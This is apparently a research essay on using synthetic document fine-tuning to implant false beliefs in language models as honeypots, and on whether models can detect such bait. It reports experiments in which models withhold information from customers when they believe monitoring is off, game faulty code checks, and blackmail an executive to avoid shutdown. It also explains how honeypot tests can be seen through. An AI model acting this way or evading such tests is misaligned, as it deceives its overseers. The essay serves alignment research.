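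The conclusion does follow if the earlier steps hold. Suppose a share $m$ of models would misbehave if they thought they could get away with it. Each of these believes the bait with probability $b$ and, if it believes it, misbehaves in the test with probability $t$. If other models never misbehave, then after a clean result

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{m(1-bt)}{m(1-bt) + (1-m)}.$$

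With $m = 10\%$ and $t = 90\%$, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to about 2% if $b$ is 90%, but only to about 8% if $b$ is 20%. These numbers are invented. The objection applies only to clean results. A model that takes the bait still reveals that it is misaligned, provided that the implanting didn't cause the misbehaviour.

The premise about traces is true of the simplest form of SDF. It is less reliable when developers mix in other text, which sometimes hides the trace from ADL. Developers can check whether it does for a particular bait because they have the reference model.

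### What a model can notice about itself

An outsider using ADL compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The model under test normally can't do this, because it has no copy of its earlier version to run and can't print out its activations. The shift in activations affects its computations, but the model may not be able to report the shift or recognise it as unusual.

Some experiments suggest that models have a limited ability to report changes in their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model's activations are changed, its answers about its own state change to match in some circumstances. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes researchers adding the activation pattern for writing in capital letters while a model handled a simple query. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual,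 the model could name the added idea in at least some trials.

SDF is probably harder for a model to detect in itself than an injected vector. The injection experiments leave the model's weights unchanged, so the added vector stands out against its normal processing. SDF changes the same weights the model would use to detect it, and a constant shift on every text leaves the model nothing unshifted to compare it with.

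According to the survey, the wider evidence is mixed. A model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests the first model had some private information. But a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

Models can sometimes name the subject of an implanted claim, but there is no evidence so far that they recognise the claim as false or use the differences that probes find.

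A model could also catch the falsehood without introspection, by reasoning about the claim's content. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps encountering outside information might gradually correct an implanted belief. An agent with access to its own weights and an earlier release could run ADL on itself, though a developer can withhold that access during a test. The weakest part of the argument is therefore the assumption that the model can also read a trace that outsiders can read.

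### Knowing about the method

Even a model that suspected a claim had been implanted might still believe it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by teaching models about SDF, using the text of a post by Wang and colleagues from which they had removed all references to their own test claims. They trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before implanting the false claims. For other models, they implanted the claims first and then put the post in the system prompt. Neither approach reduced belief in the claims.

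Those models had information about the technique but not about which claims it had implanted. The training data for future models may include the original papers, which name the claims. A model trained on an account of the "ignore" comment experiment would have good reason to distrust that bait, so developers would need unpublished claims.

The researchers then labelled the training documents as false. One label stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The labels weakened belief only in egregious claims. Training still implanted the more plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the labelled documents as untrustworthy when asked directly.

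Slocum and colleagues found one approach that prevented belief. They trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that summarised the false world, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model believed none of the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly weakened belief in the others. The researchers suspect that this kind of training changes how the model role-plays without changing its ordinary answers.

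A model might resist SDF in the same way, by treating the documents as fiction during training. The experiment doesn't show that any model would do this without being told to.

It would also be unreasonable for a model to reject everything it learned from synthetic documents. Anthropic uses them in Claude's ordinary alignment training, so a model that recognised their traces would still have to work out which documents were meant to set up a honeypot.

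### More capable models

More capable models might recognize the bait where these did not, though size alone doesn't seem to help. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. The method also worked very well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried. But none of these models had a hidden aim that would give it a reason to be suspicious.

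Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, tested newer models that did. In one test, Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, sells fitness subscriptions. The company sends its renewal notice a week after the cancellation deadline, and a customer asks whether there is anything to know before paying. Kimi's prompt includes a secret goal of selling as many subscriptions as possible, an instruction to pursue it only when nobody will read the conversation, and a warning that evaluators sometimes pretend not to be watching.

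Kimi recognised the situation as a test every time. When the prompt included a notice that conversations weren't being saved, Kimi doubted the notice in 87% of runs and withheld the information from the customer in only 11%.

The researchers then trained Kimi on synthetic documents in which AI developers test their models inside this company's systems, and IT migrations regularly disable the monitoring. Afterwards, Kimi doubted the notice in 10% of runs and withheld the information in 90%. Given this story, the model can know that it is being tested and still believe that the monitoring has failed.

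The table shows the results before and after SDF for this test and four others.

| Test | Model | Doubted the notice | Misbehaved with the notice | Misbehaved when monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling subscriptions | Kimi K2.6 | 87% → 10% | 11% → 90% | 3% → 14% |
| Reporting data that miss a target | Kimi K2.6 | 81% → 36% | 15% → 59% | 1% → 1% |
| Code that must pass a faulty check | DeepSeek V3.1 | 42% → 8% | 16% → 58% | 0% → 0% |
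| Code with one accepted answer | Kimi K2.6 | 41% → 0% | 39% → 100% | 3% → 32% |
| Selling subscriptions | GPT OSS 120B, trained to seek reward | 46% → 30% | 9% → 33% | below 1% → below 1% |

The second row shows the more successful of the two combinations of notice and documents that worked. The other combinations made no significant difference, so a developer can't assume that a story will work just because it is plausible.

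The last row is the most realistic, because GPT OSS got its tendency from training and its prompt didn't tell it to pursue a particular goal, whereas Kimi and DeepSeek were acting on instructions. SDF had one of its smallest effects in that row. Haroen and colleagues had looked for a model that conceals bad intentions without such instructions, but none of the 13 open reasoning models they tried did so reliably. Those models mostly either refused, out of honesty, to misbehave or misbehaved while acknowledging the test.

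These results support part of the objection. A capable model can recognise a honeypot and behave well for that reason, as Kimi did before SDF. The results also show that SDF can remove most of the suspicion in current models, but this may not hold for future ones. The researchers typically revised each story about three times to close loopholes they found by reading the models' written reasoning. A developer couldn't do this with a model that kept its suspicions out of its written reasoning. Haroen and colleagues also warn that very advanced models might discount beliefs that seem too convenient, or resist the fine-tuning itself.

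If a model doesn't misbehave more after synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), it may be well behaved, but it may also have rejected the implanted story or had too little to gain from misbehaving.

### When the bait distorts the test

Bait can also fail by being too prominent. SDF often makes a model bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong, and in a honeypot this can produce false alarms. Suppose that a model hiding backdoors writes an "ignore" comment in 30% of its programs and an honest model does so in 0.1%. A comment is then 300 times as likely to come from the first model. If the training makes the phrase so familiar that an honest model uses it in 5% of programs, the ratio falls to 6. (These figures are invented too.)

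A model that often thinks about broken monitoring might consider misbehaviour that would not otherwise have occurred to it, so the test would exaggerate the danger. Mixing in web pages and masking a tag should reduce both problems.

To separate the effect of the bait from more general changes, Haroen and colleagues subtract the rate of misbehaviour when monitored from the rate when the model is told that monitoring is off:

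$$g = r_{\text{unmonitored}} - r_{\text{monitored}}.$$

They then compare $g$ before and after SDF. For the code with one accepted answer, $g$ rose from 36 to 68 percentage points. Misbehaviour with the notice rose by 61 points, but misbehaviour under monitoring also rose by 29, so only the remaining 32 points count as a response to the bait.

The subtraction can't remove a change that occurs only when the notice is present. For example, the documents might teach a model that cheating is normal during an outage. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on the ordinary GPT OSS 120B, which had no training in reward seeking, and the procedure correctly found nothing. Training the reward seeker on unrelated documents didn't significantly increase misbehaviour either. The researchers conclude that at most a minority of the effect came from a change in what the model was inclined to do.

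Other documents have changed that inclination. Jose and Stastny trained a model to see reward hacking as acceptable, then gave it a chance to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. It misbehaved more often than the original model, even before it had learned to cheat on any task. If a developer had implanted that belief as bait, the test would have partly measured a fault the developer had introduced.

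SDF can also make a bad model look better. Haroen and colleagues found that it tended to weaken the reward seeker's existing inclination to seek reward. It also often damaged models' reasoning in alignment tests, while leaving scores on ordinary capability tests largely unchanged. They reduced this damage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's predictions on them.

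### Putting the claim in the prompt

SDF requires a new training run for every bait. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained the model mentioned in the first section to accept claims placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained their main version of Qwen3-8B on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims. They also added ordinary questions so the model would behave normally when the tag was empty or irrelevant.

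The model counted as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, the original model did so 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When the model had just read a false claim in the tag, the J-lens found almost no words such as "wrong" in its activations, about as few as for a true claim.

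When users objected, the belief was weaker than with ordinary SDF. After two rebuttals, the model still held the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. More reinforcement learning raised the 47% to 55%, but it rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the tag, so it may partly have taught the model to hide the claim's source. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with about 90% of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time. It was mostly following the tag as an instruction.

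The first attempts to use the method in a safety test failed. Sutradhar and Roger used a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The trained Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs. When the tag included a claim that the scenario was a real deployment, it did so in 8 of 120, which is not a clear difference. Even without the claim, the model rarely wrote that the scenario was a test, so the claim had little suspicion to remove.

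The training itself had a much larger effect. The original model blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in 33 of 240. A developer who tested only the trained model would have greatly underestimated how often the original one does this.

An auditor who compared the trained model's weights with the original's would not find the bait, because the weights are the same whether the tag later contains a claim about monitoring or about something else. ADL or Diff Mining might show that someone had trained the model on documents with tags, and might also reveal some of the training claims. Even this trace could be faint, since the documents cover 31 fields, from astronomy to video games, and broad training tends to leave little for ADL to detect.

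An auditor would need the prompt to find the bait, which is written out there in full, and the model can read it there too. The model only has to learn that claims in this tag are unreliable, without detecting anything in its own activations. The method is therefore convenient for testing a model that treats claims in the tag as true, but poorly suited to deceiving one that has learned what the tag is for.

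### Good bait is hard to audit

Good bait should be plausible, rarely come up where it is irrelevant, and fit with what the model already knows. The same qualities help someone plant a falsehood unnoticed. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, models represented false events set after their knowledge cutoff so much like real knowledge that even adversarial probes couldn't distinguish the two. A model would probably find nothing wrong with such a claim, and neither would an auditor who had access only to that model.

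Claims that add something new may also work better than claims that contradict what a model has learned. Jose and Stastny failed to break the link between cheating and broader misbehaviour, but they created a new one. They trained a model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences. When the model later learned to cheat, it began to reason about ethical questions in that way. A story about one company's logging failures mostly adds something new, whereas the claim that AI developers never monitor their models would have to override much of what a model has learned.

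Better methods for hiding an implanted claim improve honeypots but also make sabotage harder to detect. A method that lets models recognise their own implanted beliefs would help a model report that someone had tampered with it, but would also help a misaligned model avoid a honeypot.

A developer who plants bait has an advantage over the model under test, because the developer keeps the reference model and knows the implanted claim. The model under test may therefore be unable to detect bait that the developer can detect by comparing the two models. An outside auditor can make the same comparison if the developer shares the reference model, but may then find the bait and mistake it for tampering.

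Wang and colleagues recommend caution about using SDF outside research, partly because models that expect people to alter their beliefs may stop trusting what people tell them. If developers use it on a widely deployed model, they suggest announcing this publicly and telling the model that it has been through SDF, though not necessarily which claims were planted. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this disclosure would do little harm to a honeypot with current models, since knowing about the method did not weaken the models' belief in the planted claims. An outside auditor would still need the developer's list of planted claims to distinguish them from claims planted by someone else.
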